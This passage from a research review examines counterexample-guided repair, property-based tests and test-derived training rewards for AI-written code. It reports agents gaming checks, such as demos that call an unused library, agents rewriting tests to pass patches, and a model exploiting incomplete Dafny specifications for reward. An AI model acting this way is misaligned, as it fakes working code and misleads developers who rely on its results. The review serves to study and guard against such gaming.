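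Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and found violations in 34.4% of them. One patch let users assign values to a list in reverse order but changed the list while still reading from it, so assigning the list 1, 2, 3 to itself in reverse would give 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1. The rate seems to be much lower for small, fully specified problems. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, given a problem statement and one reference solution, found 589 faulty programs among 20,375 accepted submissions, or about 3%. Both figures depend on what the auditing models found, so neither rules out further faults.

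TestJack would probably have struggled with the Angular table. Its first model might well have found the unused library, since it searches for untested code behind a part that passes. But the reference was written in React, so a test that imports an Angular library could not run on it. A browser test could run on both versions, but only through the demo.

A structural audit would have caught the problem, as Ma and colleagues' own did. A blog post for Codex users, also called *Building to the Test* (2026), suggests a script that runs one after each edit, checking that other programs can import the library and seeing what happens when its functions are made to do nothing. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a broader audit, in which an agent that did not write the program compares it with the specification and a checklist of features, and sends it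 back if anything is missing. Such an auditor would presumably notice that there was no library. But a structural audit alone would not have found the 33 to 74 behaviours missing from the libraries that agents built without access to the tests.

An agent that knows about the audit can also tailor its code to pass it. If the audit only counts calls from the demo to the library, the demo can call the library and ignore the result. Disabling the library would expose this, because the tests would still pass without it. An agent could get past that check too by writing a library that works only with its own demo. To detect that, a developer would need to try the library in a second application that the agent had never seen.

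## Whether counterexamples help a model correct its program

When a property-based test fails, developers can give the failing input to a language model and ask it to correct its program. If a pricing program charges £24 for a £30 basket that doesn't qualify for a discount, the model may infer from this one case that the program discounts every basket.

Showing the model the counterexample may not help much, for two reasons. The model may treat the £30 basket as a special case and leave the other baskets wrong. The developer could also easily discard the program and have the model write new ones from the original request until one passes, which researchers call resampling. Resampling uses only the pass or fail result of the check, so showing the counterexample is worthwhile only if it works better than resampling with the same amount of computation.

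### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Correcting programs with counterexamples is older than language models. In the 2000s, Armando Solar-Lezama and his colleagues developed counterexample-guided inductive synthesis for Sketch, a system in which a programmer leaves gaps in a program and the computer fills them. A synthesiser proposes a program that is right on every input collected so far, and a verifier looks for an input on which that program is wrong. If the verifier finds one, it adds the input to the collection and the synthesiser proposes again.

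Suppose a shop takes 20% off baskets of £50 or more. The programmer supplies the template "if the total is at least £a, take b% off". Both a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so there are 10,201 possible programs. The verifier compares each proposed program with the shop's old pricing program on baskets that cost a whole number of pounds.

1. The synthesiser has no examples yet, so it proposes a = 0 and b = 0, which never gives a discount. The verifier finds that an £80 basket should cost £64.
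2. The synthesiser proposes a = 0 and b = 20, which is right for £80. The verifier finds that a £30 basket should cost £30, not £24.
3. The synthesiser proposes a = 31 and b = 20, which is right for both. The verifier finds that a £49 basket should cost £49.
4. The synthesiser proposes a = 50 and b = 20, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

Every proposal has to be right on the whole collection, so a rejected program can never come back and the search must end. The template also leaves no room for a special case at £30. A language model has neither safeguard, so it can add a line that returns 30 whenever the total is 30, or fix the £30 basket and break the £80 one. A developer who uses a language model as the synthesiser therefore needs to keep the old counterexamples, rerun them after every repair, and search for new ones.

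### Choosing which failure to show

Property-Generated Solver, the system in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, runs two agents in a loop. The Generator writes the program. The Tester reads the problem description and writes up to five properties, code to check them, and a script that produces 20 inputs. When the program violates a property, the Tester sends the Generator the input, the wrong output and a description of the property. The loop runs at most five times.

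Separating the agents is meant to stop one mistake from affecting both the program and its test. For example, a model that doesn't account for repeated prime factors may write a program that returns 2 and 3 for 12, and then a test that expects 2 and 3. Checking the property that the factors multiply to 12 exposes the mistake. However, both agents run on the same model, so they may still misinterpret a request in the same way.

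The paper reports results for three models, all now old, on HumanEval, MBPP and 880 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 64.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt and 74.5% with Property-Generated Solver. It solved 72.5% with the best competing method, Self-Debugging, in which the model explains its code and repairs it using the problem's public tests. Across all the models and benchmarks, Property-Generated Solver beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points. The paper's headline gains of 23.1% to 37.3% are relative improvements on problems that are hard for the models to solve directly.

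The properties found faults that the public tests missed. Of the LiveCodeBench problems that the model failed at first but could solve with feedback from the hidden tests, it solved 46.6% with feedback from the public tests alone and 75.9% when the property tests were added.

But the score depended on which failing input the Tester showed. Always choosing the shortest gave the 74.5%, while choosing the one of median length gave 72.1% and the longest gave 71.5%. Both are below Self-Debugging's 72.5%, so the system's whole lead over its best rival on this benchmark came from showing short failures. Choosing the input that ran the most lines of code, a common rule in bug-finding, also gave 72.1%. The paper suggests that a model follows the program's steps on the failing input, much as a person would, and loses track when there are too many.

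In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on much longer inputs. They collected 200 incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted for 20 programming-contest tasks. The median failing input was about 1 MB. For each task, their system, ReduceFix, has a model write a script that shrinks the failing input. The scripts shortened 95% of the inputs, by 89% on average.

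In one case, a program compared two lists but stopped when the shorter one ran out. Given the original failing input, which was over 3 MB, a small Qwen model added only a superficial check. After ReduceFix cut the input to three lines, the same model added a second loop to handle the rest of the longer list. This repair was not specific to the input the model had seen, and the program passed every test.

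Yang and colleagues gave four models the task and the incorrect program, with either the original failing input, a reduced version of it, or no failing input. Each model wrote ten patches per program. The table shows the share of the 200 programs for which at least one patch was correct.

| Model | No failing input | Original input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
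| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The original input never helped, and it made three of the models worse. One reason may be that the prompts left out relevant parts of it. ReduceFix keeps only the first and last lines of an input that is too long for the prompt, and the prompts with original inputs averaged about 31 KB, so it must have cut most of the inputs heavily.

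Every model did better with the reduced input than with no failing input, but for DeepSeek-V3 the difference was one program out of 200. The paper's largest reported improvement, 53.8%, is GLM-4-9B's rise from 6.5% to 10.0%, or seven more programs. The models also seemed to need the input itself, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 20.0% both with no failing input and when it was given only the wrong lines of output and their correct versions.

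This experiment is a fairly well-controlled test of whether a counterexample helps a model that is already repairing a program, because every condition had ten attempts. It doesn't compare repair with resampling, since the model always saw the incorrect program. ReduceFix also needs a correct program to tell whether a shortened input still fails, and someone who wants new software usually doesn't have one.

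### Searching for disagreements between C and Rust

When a model translates a program, the original can supply the counterexamples. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) studied a system that translates C into Rust. The system tries to compile the Rust code and returns any errors to the model. Once the code compiles, it compares the two versions by differential fuzzing, which keeps generating inputs until the results differ or time runs out. Eniser and colleagues used the same kind of check for Rust translations in 2024.

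Weiss and colleagues tried the system on 50 C files, 30 of them private code from the car industry that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. With GPT-4o mini and no feedback, at least one of five runs succeeded for 69% of files. One round of feedback raised this to 78%, but three more rounds added only one more point. They concluded that after the first round it often makes more sense to start a new translation. The newer reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini also gained a lot from the first round and much less from later ones.

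It is unclear how much of this gain came from counterexamples. In the first round of feedback, the share of files whose translation compiled rose from 88% to 98%, so fixing compiler errors could account for the whole improvement. The fuzzer that supplied the counterexamples was also used to determine whether the final translation succeeded. It searched again after every repair, so it could detect a repair that worked for only one input, but no other test covered behaviour that the fuzzer failed to reach.

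*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ACToR, which is closer to Solar-Lezama's method because it keeps every counterexample. A translator agent first writes a Rust version that passes 15 starting tests. A second agent, the discriminator, then reads the C and Rust programs, builds a fuzzer for them, and picks three inputs on which they behave differently. ACToR adds these inputs to a set of tests, never removing any, and the translator tries to pass the whole set. The agents repeat this ten times.

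Li and colleagues tested ACToR on six small command-line programs, with at least 60 hidden tests for each. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 89.2% to 98.2%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.7% without the loop. If the translator had only added special cases for the inputs it saw, its score on the hidden tests should have barely changed. Keeping the old tests and searching for new ones therefore seems to deal with the first of the two doubts, at least when a reference is available.

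They also compared ACToR with a similar loop in which the second agent wrote tests to run more lines of the C program, without looking for disagreements. This loop cost $220 and ACToR cost $211. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the other loop's tests, but the other loop's translations passed only 42.4% of ACToR's. The gap probably exaggerates ACToR's advantage, because its discriminator had chosen tests that broke an earlier translation. Still, the result is good evidence that it is better to spend money on looking for disagreements than on running more of the code.

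However, none of ACToR's four baselines writes several new translations and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements, so the comparison is not evidence against resampling. The $211 might have paid for quite a few new translations.

### When the check is wrong

A failure shows only that the program's behaviour is inconsistent with the check. The program or the property may be wrong, or the generator may have produced an invalid input. Suppose the factorization task specifies that N will be at least 2, but the generator produces 0. No list of primes multiplies to 0, so every program fails the test, including the correct ones.

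Most systems deal with this by screening checks before showing the model a failure. Property-Generated Solver discards a property if it rejects a correct answer from the problem's public examples, and it prefers properties that reject outputs already known to be wrong. This catches obvious mistakes, but a property can be wrong in cases the examples don't cover. The shuffling relation that wrongly rejected a stable sort would pass this screening if none of the public examples contained a tie.

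A reference program makes it easier to screen tests. ACToR accepts a test only if the C program runs successfully on it. It also compiles the C program in two ways and rejects the test if the outputs differ, which removes tests whose results vary by chance and probably some that trigger undefined behaviour. Weiss and colleagues' fuzzer ignores a crash if the C program crashes too.

The difficult case is a bug report with no reference, where the test may be the model's own guess about what the user wants. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of that guess matters. In its system, a Test agent writes a test for the behaviour described in the report. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, then freezes it so that the Repair agent can't weaken it. The Repair agent writes a patch and can revise it up to five times while the test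 still fails.

In one successful example, fixing a Django bug required raising an error whenever a certain argument had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list raised no error. The generated test failed on this case, and the Repair agent corrected the condition.

But requiring a test to fail on the unrepaired code doesn't ensure that the test is right. A test that checks for the wrong behaviour will usually fail on both the unrepaired code and a correct patch. Tao and colleagues therefore also measured how often a test failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it. Tests written by Qwen-3.5-35B did so on 22.2% of tasks, and tests by GPT-5.6 Sol on 87.8%.

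They then gave each set of tests to the same Qwen Repair agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 61.2% of the tasks without tests, 65.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, and only 57.3% with Qwen's own tests. Over the benchmark's 500 tasks, Qwen's tests therefore led the agent to break about 20 more patches than it fixed. The agent could submit a patch that failed the test if it thought the test was wrong, but this did not prevent the loss.

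A short calculation shows when this is likely to happen. Let p be the share of first attempts that are correct. Suppose the check rejects a correct program with probability a, and the model then breaks it with probability b. Suppose also that the check rejects a wrong program with probability d, and the model then fixes it with probability r. One round of repair changes the share of correct programs by

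(1 − p)dr − pab

With a = 5%, b = 50%, d = 50% and r = 30%, repair raises the share of correct programs by almost 10 percentage points if 30% of first attempts are correct. If 90% are correct, repair lowers it by about 0.75 points, because nearly half of the failures reported to the model are false. Stronger models therefore need more reliable checks, unless they are also better at recognising when a check is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests seem to have been reliable enough for repairing its own patches, since they raised its score from 81.5% to 85.7%.

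Even a correct test may cover too little. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest the gain was smaller because the Test agent concentrates on one behaviour, while SWE-bench Pro tasks often require several.

Some other systems let the test change during the repair. They can then correct a bad test, but as Tao and colleagues point out, changing the test also changes the standard the patch has to meet. An agent that controls both can make any patch pass by changing the test to match. Freezing the test prevents this, but a wrong test then stays wrong through all five revisions.

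### Repairing or starting again

*EXECCRITIC* reports an improvement from 61.2% to 72.6% after training both Qwen agents for their roles. Tao and colleagues state that this is not a comparison at equal compute, because the full system also spends tokens on writing tests and revising patches. Property-Generated Solver has the same limitation. It scored 74.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 67.8% for CodeT, which chooses among several programs, but the paper does not report how CodeT would score with the same number of tokens.

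Repair should be compared with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute after a failure. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems are easy, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The first attempt succeeds 45% of the time. But most failures are on hard problems, so a fresh attempt after a failure succeeds only about 23% of the time. A repair that uses as much compute as a fresh attempt therefore has to beat 23% rather than 45%. If it uses twice as much, because the model also has to read the old program and the failure, it has to beat two fresh attempts, at least one of which succeeds about 33% of the time.

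*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) made this kind of comparison with earlier models. In several cases, fresh attempts matched or beat repair for the same compute, especially when the budget was small. Repair became significantly more effective when the researchers artificially improved the feedback, which suggests that vague or mistaken explanations were part of the problem.

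*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates the effect of receiving feedback from that of seeing the failed program, two effects that most studies combine. It compares fresh attempts, repair with real feedback, and a placebo in which the model sees its failed program but learns nothing useful about the failure. For models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the gains from real feedback over the placebo were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, none of them statistically significant. The two smaller models did 6.1 and 6.9 points worse with the placebo than with a fresh start, so seeing the failed program seems to have held them back. Yang and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this, because their models saw the incorrect program in every condition.

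*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found nearly the opposite on HumanEval. Repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of the four models, all but the one with 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But the repair runs always used the most likely next word, while the resampling runs picked words more randomly, which alone could have affected the results. Repair also stops at the first success, so if the token count for resampling includes all five attempts even when an early one was correct, part of the saving comes from how the researchers counted tokens.

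Larger models may make better use of feedback, which would reconcile these results. ReduceFix doesn't fit this explanation very well, since the reduced input helped a 7-billion-parameter model much more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek-V3 may not have needed to see a failure to find most of the faults it could fix.

For now, a sensible policy for small programs is to try one repair with a short, well-screened counterexample and, if that fails, start again. This fits Weiss and colleagues' results, and in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* about half of the possible gain came within the first two attempts, whichever method the model used. The policy doesn't suit large programs such as the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, because one miscompiled expression wouldn't justify rewriting the whole compiler.

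To settle the dispute for small programs, researchers could give the same model the same total budget in four conditions: fresh attempts, repair after being told only that the program failed, repair with the generator's original counterexample, and repair with a shrunken one. The budget should cover writing the checks and shrinking the inputs. Every condition should use the same checks, randomness and stopping rule, and researchers should judge the final programs with held-out tests. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether seeing the failed program hurts, and the other two would show how much the counterexample adds.

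## Whether these checks make a sound training reward

Training changes the model that writes all the programs, rather than just one program as repair does. Wrong verdicts are also harder to notice in training, because a single run can produce hundreds of thousands of programs that nobody reads.

### From verdicts to updates

The training studies below all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of programs for one problem, and the check gives each program i a score rᵢ. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the formula for a program's advantage, which determines how training treats it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

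Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean score and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four programs in a group of ten pass and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.2 and each failing program about −0.8. If two of the four passing programs are wrong, training reinforces them as much as the two correct ones.

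If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often when problems are hard. If only 1% of a model's attempts are right, 85% of groups of 16 will have no passing program, even with a perfect check.

### How much false acceptance the reward can tolerate

Let t be the probability that the check accepts a right program and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, right programs earn t on average and wrong programs earn f, so the expected gap between them is t − f. If a share p of the programs are right, the mean score is about pt + (1 − p)f. Subtracting this mean gives

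- (1 − p)(t − f) for a right program
- −p(t − f) for a wrong program

On average, training favours correct programs whenever the check accepts a larger share of them (t) than of incorrect programs (f). A check that accepts 95% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones still favours the correct ones, because t exceeds f by 0.65.

The programs that earn the reward are a less reassuring group. The share of them that are right is

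pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 20% of the model's programs are right and 95% of those pass. If f, the share of wrong programs that pass, is 30%, only 44% of rewarded programs are right. Cutting f to 5% raises this to 83%. On hard problems, even 5% is too high. If 1% of the model's programs are right, an f of 5% means that only 16% of rewarded programs are right, and f has to be below about 1% for most rewarded programs to be right.

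The formula for the average gap also hides differences between wrong programs. Suppose the 30% false acceptance comes entirely from one shortcut that always passes, such as returning an empty list. The mean score is still 0.43, but the shortcut scores 0.57 above it, while right programs average only 0.52 above it because the check rejects 5% of them. Training therefore pushes the model slightly harder towards the shortcut than towards the right answer, although t − f is still 0.65. Running the same check on more inputs would not help, since the shortcut passes on all of them.

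More inputs help with ordinary faults, but they take a lot of computation in training. Each run in Li and colleagues' study took 768 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or nearly 800,000 programs in all. Testing each program on 100 inputs would take about 79 million executions.

The false acceptance rate can also rise during training. As the model stops making mistakes that the check catches easily, a larger share of its wrong programs have rare faults or faults that the check can't detect. A rate measured on the model's early programs may therefore be too low for its later ones.

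### When one property is invalid

False rejection does little harm if some correct programs still pass. For example, training on the comparison with a stable sort would steer the model towards program A's way of ordering ties and away from program D's, but the user would accept either.

An invalid property is more serious because it can reject every correct program. Suppose a model writes ten properties for each task, and each has an independent 95% chance of being valid. All ten will be valid for only about 60% of tasks (0.95¹⁰). To raise this to 95%, each property would need about a 99.5% chance of being valid. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since mistakes may cluster on a few unclear requests and leave more tasks with ten valid properties.

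In the sorting task, an invalid property might require each key to be greater than the one before it. Every correct sort violates this property when two keys are equal. If the test also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, no program can pass on a list with equal keys, so the model learns nothing from the task. Without the permutation property, program C, which drops records with repeated keys, passes and earns the reward.

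Scoring a program by the share of properties it satisfies reduces this danger. If one property in ten is invalid, a correct program would score 0.9 instead of 0. But wrong programs also get partial credit. If the two properties are ordering and permutation, the program that returns an empty list would score 0.5, because an empty list is in order.

### All-or-nothing scoring or partial credit

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring using ordinary test cases. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems, giving each program either 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests it passed. They also trained one model with RLOO, a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 held-out problems that each trained model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

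| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

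Partial credit sped up the early training of the first model under GRPO, but the advantage did not last. With 16 attempts, partial credit did slightly worse in all four comparisons, by about seven to nine problems. Giving harder tests more weight did not help consistently, and neither did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing scoring a third of the way through.

Li and colleagues then looked at 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs was right. All-or-nothing scoring gives the model nothing to learn from in these cases, so partial credit should have its greatest advantage here. They obtained a correct solution to each problem from a stronger model and found that one update based on partial credit hardly changed the trained model's probability of writing that solution.

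One reason is that a program can pass many tests with an approach that will never work. One problem asked for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied all the cells together and divided by each in turn passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the correct solution but scored lower because of a coding error. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the incorrect programs, and by its labels, partial credit in 225 of the 392 problems encouraged at least one program with an unhelpful approach and discouraged at least one that needed only a small fix. These labels may be wrong, but they are consistent with the finding that the updates did not make correct solutions more likely.

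The result is a reason for caution about property-based rewards, because some properties are much easier to satisfy than others. A program might get half the reward just for never crashing and returning a list of the right length. But Li and colleagues used tests whose answers had been checked against known solutions, so they did not measure how well partial credit protects correct programs from invalid checks. That protection could matter more when a model writes the properties.

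A developer can also make some credit conditional. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program passes its tests. A property-based reward could likewise give credit for other properties only if the most important ones hold, although someone would have to decide which properties are most important.

### Training on agreement with a reference

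*Themis*, a system by Ye, Liu and colleagues that writes tests for programming-contest problems, provides the clearest evidence on weak checks. A model reads the problem's rules and writes an input generator and a validator that rejects inputs outside the stated limits. Themis then runs a known correct solution on the valid inputs to get the expected outputs. The reward therefore checks whether a program's outputs match that solution's on inputs from a model-written generator.

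The filtering is necessary because even with DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models Ye and colleagues tried, about a quarter of the generated tests failed it, and with the weakest nearly half did. To save time during training, they cut each set to about 20 tests, chosen mainly for how well they expose wrong programs. With DeepSeek-R1, the smaller sets caught 94.7% of a collection of wrong programs written by models, compared with 89.3% for the original tests in TACO, a public dataset of contest problems. On that collection, the false acceptance rate was therefore about 5% for Themis and 11% for the original tests.

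Ye and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The training reward quickly rose to nearly 1, so almost every program had an advantage of zero. The model's average on three coding benchmarks fell from 57.2% before training to 56.7% after. They blame tests that accept wrong programs, but easy problems would produce the same pattern even with perfect tests. When they removed problems that were easy or had few tests, the average after training was 57.7%. Adding Themis's tests to the filtered dataset raised it to 58.8%.

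The last step, which is the fairest measure of what better tests add, brought a gain of 1.1 points. Replacing TACO's original tests with Themis's similarly raised four models' averages by 0.8 to 1.8 points. These modest gains fit the formula for the average gap, since cutting f from 11% to 5% changes t − f only slightly. The KodCode result suggests that very weak tests can waste an entire training run.

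Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more direct comparison in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. A model writes five inputs for each C function, and the C program's outputs on them are treated as correct. A Rust translation scores −1 if it doesn't compile or matches none of these outputs. Otherwise, its score is the share it matches. This score makes up half the reward, and the other half is a second model's score for the reasoning behind the translation.

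Before using this reward, Luo and colleagues trained each model to imitate successful translations. The table shows the percentage of 515 test programs that each version translated correctly.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.9 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| Imitation, then comparison with C | 58.1 | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| Imitation, then reasoning score | 55.9 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
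| Imitation, then both | 59.0 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Training on the comparison alone gained one program for the smallest model, 10 for the larger Qwen model and 14 for CodeGemma. The reward seems to help, but most of the improvement came from the earlier imitation training.

Five inputs also make a weak check. A translation with a fault that shows on 10% of inputs will match all five outputs 59% of the time. If only one input exposes the fault, the translation still gets 0.8 for that half of the reward. Luo and colleagues trained the model that gives the reasoning score on results from a search that used the same kind of five-input comparison, so that score isn't an independent safeguard. Rewards for writing faster graphics-processor code also rely on agreement with a reference, and agents have more ways to exploit them.

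### Training on checks that a model wrote

Themis and the C-to-Rust system take their expected outputs from a working program. Without one, a model has to predict the right output itself, and it will sometimes be wrong. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make these predictions more accurately. The model receives a problem and a faulty program, and writes a test consisting of one input and its expected output. It is rewarded for predicting the correct output, for exposing the fault with a correct test, and for using the right format. Checking the predicted output during training still requires a known correct solution.

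The training is adversarial, but only the test writer learns. Its opponent, GPT-4o-mini, writes ordinary solutions to the same problem. ATGEN picks wrong solutions that pass the test writer's latest test and uses them as the next programs for the test writer to break. This raised the share of tests that were both correct and exposed a fault from 34% to 37%, compared with 23% for GPT-4-turbo. Asking GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle faults gave worse results than using its natural mistakes.

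About a quarter of the trained test writer's tests still gave a wrong expected output. If errors were independent, a set of ten tests would be entirely correct only about 5% of the time, so all-or-nothing scoring would reject nearly every correct program. When Li and colleagues used the test writer to train a separate 3-billion-parameter coding model, they instead scored programs by the share of tests passed. That model did better than models trained on tests from two weaker test writers. They conclude that generated tests can replace human-written ones in training, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on human-written tests. They did compare the two kinds of tests for choosing among finished programs. With ten tests per problem, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time using ATGEN's tests and 38.3% using human-written tests.

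When Li and colleagues also rewarded the test writer for inputs that broke the faulty program, regardless of the expected output, 63% of its inputs exposed a fault, up from about 47%. But only 45% of its expected outputs were correct, down from 66%. The inputs that expose faults are often unusual cases, whose correct outputs are hard to predict. Property-based and metamorphic tests don't need those outputs, so they could use such inputs without this loss of accuracy.

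The closest example of training on model-written properties comes from mathematics. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to disprove false conjectures, each made by removing one hypothesis from a true theorem. For each conjecture, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python verifier that checks properties of the model's proposed counterexample, namely that it satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion.

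The theorem that an even number greater than 2 is not prime becomes false if "greater than 2" is removed, and the only positive counterexample is 2. Zouak and colleagues tried two rewards, one that gives partial credit and one that depends only on whether the answer breaks the conclusion. For correctly formatted answers to this conjecture, their formula gives the following scores.

| Answer | Valid counterexample? | Partial credit | Conclusion only |
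|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | No, it is odd | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | No, it is not prime | 0.35 | 0 |
| "None" | No | −0.20 | 0 |

The answer 3 earns full marks under the conclusion-only reward, although the verifier can detect that 3 is odd. About 59% of the final model's answers to test conjectures broke the conclusion, but only about 50% also satisfied every hypothesis, so roughly one in six of the answers that would earn full marks was not a valid counterexample.

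One author also checked 177 answers by hand, and agreed with the verifiers on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong (2 of 101). The share of wrong answers that were accepted was 2.6% (2 of 76), though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The verifiers accepted 98% of right answers, so t − f was about 0.95, which is excellent for model-written checks.

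That figure probably does not apply to the reward. If the audit had counted every answer that broke the conclusion as accepted, far more than two of the 101 should have been wrong. The audit seems to have judged the verifiers' full verdict, which also covers the hypotheses. The audited answers also came from test problems, and for every test problem Gemini had supplied a counterexample that its own verifier accepted. Two-thirds of the training problems lacked such a counterexample, so their verifiers may be less reliable.

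The two rewards produced about the same success rate on false conjectures, but partial credit unexpectedly hurt performance on true theorems. Zouak and colleagues gave the models 347 true theorems, for which the right answer is that no counterexample exists. Over four training runs, the model trained on the conclusion alone answered correctly for 66% of these on average, and the model trained with partial credit did so for 33%. They blame the credit for satisfying hypotheses, which makes a wrong counterexample worth more than answering "None". But the partial-credit reward also deducts 0.3 for answering "None", and the other reward doesn't, so the penalty alone could have trained the model to always offer a counterexample. The gap also nearly disappeared when the researchers asked the models directly whether each theorem was true, with averages of 75% and 71%.

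### The missing comparison for property and metamorphic rewards

Masud and colleagues sort the rewards in more than 50 papers, up to December 2025, into five types: execution results, similarity to a known solution, success at finding relevant code, test coverage, and learned preferences. Property-based and metamorphic checks would count as execution results, but they have no category of their own. Developers have mostly tried them on finished programs. For example, Property-Generated Solver uses properties to correct a program, while Wang and Zhu use rewordings, and Li and Hai use relations, to decide whether a program is wrong. None of these systems trains the model on the results of these checks.

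*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correctly tracing how a program runs. The model receives an existing program and an input, then predicts the values of the program's variables after each block of code. The reward compares these predictions with a real run of the program. Credit stops at the first mistake, and the final answer earns credit only if every earlier step is right. The reward doesn't measure whether the model can write a program, and it isn't metamorphic, though the name "consistency-based reinforcement learning" may suggest that it is.

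This training raised average accuracy at predicting outputs to 82.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best competing method. The average on code-writing benchmarks rose only slightly, from 72.23% to 72.36%. Partial credit seemed to help with prediction, since removing the credit for individual steps lowered accuracy by about 0.9 points. A correct first step in a program's execution is real progress towards the answer, which is often not true of passing the first few tests.

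These studies provide some direct support for differential rewards and encouraging results for model-written properties on mathematical objects. Neither result shows that training with properties or metamorphic relations would produce a model that programs better than one trained with fixed tests. To test this, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one for passing fixed examples, one for satisfying general properties, one for agreeing with a reference, and one for satisfying metamorphic relations. Each copy should have the same budget for writing checks and running programs. Further runs could combine the checks and compare model-written properties with human-corrected versions.

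Researchers should also train one more copy of the model and reward it only for using the right format. Zouak and colleagues' base model scored 13% on a standard mathematics benchmark, largely because it didn't follow the answer template, and imitation training raised the score to 55%. Without a format-only run, researchers could mistake a gain from better formatting for better programming.

Held-out tests and human reviewers who know what each user wanted should judge the final programs. Researchers should also use them to measure t and f on the model's own programs at several points in training, because a property-based reward might start with fewer false acceptances than fixed tests and end with more if the model finds a shortcut that satisfies every property.

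## How agents satisfy property-based checks without meeting their purpose

An agent's shortcuts depend on whether it can change the properties. If it cannot, it can game them only by writing a program that satisfies them without doing the task. If it writes or edits the properties itself, it can also change what the test checks. Few researchers have measured either kind of gaming with property-based tests, so most of the evidence comes from fixed example tests and formal proofs.

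### When the agent cannot change the properties

The simplest shortcut is a trivial program that satisfies a partial property, like the sorting program that returned an empty list. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that found such programs during training. It wrote code in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a set of preconditions and postconditions. Some specifications left out part of the task, and the model earned full reward for programs that met them without implementing the intended algorithm. In other tasks, the supplied code contained a helper function that gave the answer, and the model could return its result. The model's programs also became more alike during training, which might serve as a warning sign. The paper proposes removing tasks whose specifications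 are trivial or give away the answer.

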